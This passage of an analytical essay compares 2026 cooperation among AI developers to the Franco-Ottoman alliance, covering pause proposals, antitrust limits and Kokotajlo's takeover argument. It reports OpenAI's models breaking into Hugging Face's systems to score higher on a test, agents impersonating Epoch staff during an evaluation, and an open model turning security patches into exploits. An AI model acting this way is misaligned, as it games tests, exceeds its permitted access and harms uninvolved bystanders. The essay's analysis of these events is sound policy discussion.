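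Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partners need not match this spending, citing DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came near the best models with less money. Their reply is fair if the partners only want to stay close behind, but less convincing if they want to draw level, since by the same account both companies' models performed below the frontier.

According to the plan, waiting for others to release open models may also not be enough, because licences can restrict military or commercial use and governments may forbid the release of models they consider dangerous. Those who wait would also miss the revenue that pays for the next model. If this is right, mid-sized countries have a much stronger reason to combine than OpenAI or Google, which can each afford to compete alone.

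Companies share resources with rivals mostly to make money. Amazon was an early investor in Anthropic and also sells OpenAI's models. Anthropic sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although Google makes a competing model. None of these deals is aimed at a leader, and they may discourage a coalition, since Google and Amazon would lose sales if they helped ruin Anthropic.

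### Lobbying together

On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published an argument for open models and rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* places it among several rival proposals that month. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and methods that helped China build powerful open models.

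The signers had different interests. OpenAI sells closed models, while Nvidia would gain from having more developers to sell chips to. The signers were trying to influence government policy towards open models. Their letter did not target the company at the top of the index, and OpenAI was itself one of the leading developers.

A few months earlier, in April, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun sharing information about competitors who copied their models by distillation, training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. According to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, they worked through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and were worried mainly about Chinese companies. Here the strongest developers combined against weaker ones, the reverse of what Francis did.

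Critics see the same motive in some safety proposals. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's rules would protect established companies from open-model competitors. The rules could have that effect even if he sincerely fears the technology, so the objection applies whatever his motives are.

### Agreeing to slow down

The most prominent cooperation in 2026 was about slowing down, and it included the leading companies. In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause its work if other developers near the frontier did so in a way everyone could verify. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that Anthropic wanted several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. It thought that if it stopped alone, someone else would take the lead.

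Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each does better by refusing, whatever the others do. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

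An incident in July 2026 made the idea more popular. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training and that developers might have to "pace" their work. That month, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development.

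In September, Amodei made a fuller proposal in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards, and international coordination on the rate of progress. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Altman promised to admit such evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay.

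OpenAI then disclosed that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the three planned to set up their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

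It is hard to find evidence that this cooperation slowed anyone down. Anthropic released a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on 7 October. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented Astra as the company's "new frontier model". These releases did not break Altman's promise, which was about evaluators, not speed. We also can't tell from them how fast the companies were training their next models.

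| Combination | Members | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Joint development of models, proposed in November 2025 | Mid-sized states | The American and Chinese lead |
| Sharing information on distillation, April 2026 | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI | Weaker competitors, mainly Chinese |
| Open-weights letter, July 2026 | Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI | Government policy on open models |
| Endorsements of pacing, September 2026 | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind | No single company; the leading developers took part |

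Only the first of these is an alliance against a leader, and it is a proposal. The talks on slowing down are more like the truce of 1538, when the two main rivals, Francis and Charles, stopped fighting each other. Suleiman feared what the two might do to him next, and Francis did promise troops against him in 1544. Chinese developers and smaller companies could similarly worry about a safety body that its three most powerful members run.

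In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and others published a plan meant to address part of this problem. According to Lawfare's introduction to an interview with him, the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about AI research, so that neither had to race out of fear.

### Can the leader use its rivals' discoveries?

Kokotajlo (2019) had earlier argued, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that one AI project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world if it chose. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered them, so at the faster pace a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. He put the chance of one project gaining such a lead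 at 30 per cent or more.

In his model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Every project can use its own secrets and all published discoveries. The project with the most secrets therefore knows more than any other single project, even though the rest of the world makes more discoveries in total.

Rival AI developers might unite against a leader, but Kokotajlo argued that sharing AI research is harder than joining a trade embargo, because progress depends on a few very able people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would in effect be another project, which could itself gain a decisive advantage.

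In the discussion under the post, he added that a coalition has to stop the leader from using its members' discoveries, or the leader will benefit from their work and stay ahead. The coalition could try to cut the leader off completely, but if it were powerful enough for that, it could simply shut the leader down. Otherwise it has to keep secrets, which is harder for a large group of companies than for one. To prevent leaks, it would probably have to concentrate power in a few executives. He also expected rivals to form two or three groups of similar strength instead of all joining against one.

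Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose view of the future Kokotajlo had started from, disagreed on several points:

- Progress depends more on computing power, energy and data than on a few gifted people, so a coalition could look much like the ordinary economy.
- Companies already use one another's private discoveries by paying for them. A project that sells nothing earns less, and so has less to spend on its next advance.
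- It seemed odd to assume that the leader could spy on everyone else while they could not spy on the leader.
- If a project's discoveries made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world simply by selling its products.

He did accept that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo answered that investors could support a secretive project for several years before the lost sales mattered, and governments could do so even more easily. He doubted that a company could take over the world through sales alone, because it would attract attention, and then governments would tax or nationalise it, or others would copy it.

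The evidence from 2026 supports Christiano's view on spending. Anthropic's compute bill is so large that a company without sales would need an extremely patient backer. The distillation dispute also suggests that leading companies' discoveries leak out through the products they sell, so a leader cannot learn from its rivals without them also learning something from it.

Kokotajlo later wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a more basic mistake, confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 100 discoveries that its rivals lack. If the rivals make 100 discoveries a year, they need a year to catch up. If progress speeds up tenfold and they make 1,000 a year, they need about five weeks. To stay a year ahead at that rate, the leader would have to have 1,000 such discoveries.

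This correction also weakens his case against coalitions, although he did not apply it to them. Rivals that publish everything they find will not overtake the leader that way, because the leader can use their findings too. But sharing lets them work faster, so each of the leader's secrets keeps it ahead for less time. They can therefore narrow the lead without keeping secrets from the leader, as long as the leader makes only a small share of all discoveries. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a rapid advance would probably gain a decisive advantage.

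He also still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. The seven weeks between Astra and Fable in September 2026 are much shorter than that. The six-to-seven-month gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity is within the range, but the shortest leads in that range would be decisive only if progress were a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

### What antitrust law allows

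American law makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange than most other kinds of cooperation. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they automatically condemn some types, including agreements to limit output. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause would look like an agreement to limit output, since rival companies would be promising one another not to build or sell new models.

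The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how it is arranged. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, the scheme still looks like a joint restraint but is easier to defend than a formal agreement between the companies, which carries the most risk.

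To make a pause work, competitors need to notify one another, check compliance and punish anyone who breaks the terms, but these steps also help to prove that an agreement exists. A safety justification might not protect them. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court rejected the defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

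OpenAI sees less of a problem. It believes that it, Anthropic and Google need no antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety, according to the Norwegian news report *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet* (Digi.no). OpenAI and Felstead may both be right, because much safety work does not limit output. Joint testing, for example, does not stop anyone from selling a model. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, incident reports and shared compute for safety research alongside pauses.

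Companies that pooled research to catch up would also have a better defence than companies that paused, since they could argue that they were adding a competitor. The law may therefore make it easier for weaker developers to combine against a leader than for all developers to slow down together. In an earlier piece for Lawfare, Felstead proposed safe harbours for responsible cooperation. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain danger levels, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He does not expect Congress to pass one soon.

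### Where the comparison with Francis and Suleiman holds

Kokotajlo reasons from the Industrial Revolution and the great powers of the twentieth century, while Abecassis and colleagues cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. The comparison with Francis and Suleiman can suggest what to look for, but one sixteenth-century alliance isn't enough to predict what AI companies will do.

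AI companies have worked together despite competing, much as Francis and Suleiman did despite hostility. OpenAI signed Huang's letter on open models, and Altman said that its researchers had helped to shape the petition on pacing, although the two movements saw very different dangers. But a company gives up little by signing a letter or endorsing an essay. Suleiman sent 110 galleys, and none of the companies has yet given a rival anything so valuable without being paid for it.

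Rivals can also hold back a leader without trusting each other. Charles had to divide his forces between two wars even when his enemies did not coordinate them. Similarly, each new model from Anthropic or Google limits how long OpenAI can stay ahead and how much it can charge. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it cut the standard price for using the model by 20 per cent, and open Chinese models were already attracting customers who wanted lower costs. The companies would have competed like this without an alliance, so a coalition of AI developers, like the one between Francis and Suleiman, should be credited only with the pressure it adds to what its members would have exerted separately.

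Vague promises are another similarity. Religious law gave both rulers a reason to write of friendship and avoid the word "league", and antitrust law gives companies a reason to make parallel public statements instead of signing a contract. Vague promises let partners deny that they have an alliance, but also leave them little to point to when someone fails to act. Anthropic itself says that a credible pause needs rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but the endorsements of September 2026 included none of these.

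Outsiders can suffer as well. The people of Nice had no part in the quarrel over Milan, but the allies besieged their town, which was then sacked. Hugging Face was likewise uninvolved in the test that led OpenAI's models to attack it. Even safety work can harm bystanders. In October 2026, during an outside evaluation of how AI systems behave, AI agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data.

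A coalition that released powerful open models to weaken a leader could do more damage, because it could not control who used them. Epoch's researchers got one open model, GLM 5.3, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Francis's ambassador could at least plead with Barbarossa, but a coalition could not recall a model once thousands of people had downloaded it.

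### Where it fails

Charles remained the strongest ruler in western Europe for most of Francis's reign, so Francis could spend twenty years looking for help against him. The leading AI model changes every few weeks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic expected to need several months just to set up a standards body. By the time a coalition against one company was ready, another might be ahead. A coalition would make more sense against a country's lead in computing power, which changes more slowly.

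AI companies also answer to governments, whereas Francis and Suleiman had no higher authority over them. By Anthropic's account, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, in June 2026. Louie writes in *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* that Anthropic decided the only practical way to comply was to switch both off for everyone, three days after Fable's release. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government can therefore stop a leading company, or a coalition against it, in a way that no pope or emperor could stop Francis. It can also protect a company it considers useful in competition with China.

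The parallel to Francis's alliance with the sultan is weakest in its most dramatic form, an American company joining a Chinese one against an American leader, because the American company would need its own government's permission. Segal expects the largest companies to become powerful political actors and thinks they could seize power if they built superintelligence, but by late 2026 they still depended on states for permission to operate.

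Sharing an AI model also differs from lending a fleet. Each of Suleiman's galleys could be in only one place at a time, the fleet needed thousands of tonnes of bread to winter at Toulon, and Barbarossa took the ships home in 1544. Once a developer shares a model's weights, its partner can easily copy them and keep using them after the partnership ends. An AI company that gave its best model to a despised rival would be permanently helping a future competitor. Abandonment is therefore a greater threat than it was for Francis, who never had to fear that Suleiman would make a separate peace and then use French ships against him.

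Weaker developers can also benefit from copying without forming an alliance. They can learn from published research, download open models and imitate a leader's products, so they have less need to combine. But they cannot copy chips, which is why Abecassis and colleagues put so much emphasis on pooling them.

A lead in AI research may also grow by itself. If models can do much of the work of building their successors, the company with the best ones may improve faster than everyone else. Segal writes that mid-sized countries might then never catch up. Charles's power did not compound like this. He gained territory and silver, but he kept running out of money because his scattered lands cost so much to defend. If AI systems do greatly speed up their own development, a coalition that forms a year late could already be too far behind to catch the leader. The lead changed hands often up to late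 2026, which suggests that no leading company had yet pulled away in this manner.

The most important difference is that developers who rush to catch up may release a system that nobody can control, whereas Francis and Suleiman risked losing a campaign if they hurried. Felstead describes a "race to the bottom", in which each company cuts back on testing because it expects its rivals to do so. A coalition could reduce this pressure by turning several competitors into one, and its members could share the cost of safety research. But it would also bring the followers closer to the leader, which might cut its own tests to stay ahead.

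Whether pooling makes AI safer therefore depends partly on what the members promise one another. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to make reliability a selling point, and customers in high-value industries may well pay for it. Members would find the promise hardest to keep when a release was due and the leader had just moved further ahead. Anthropic gives a related warning that a pause could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.
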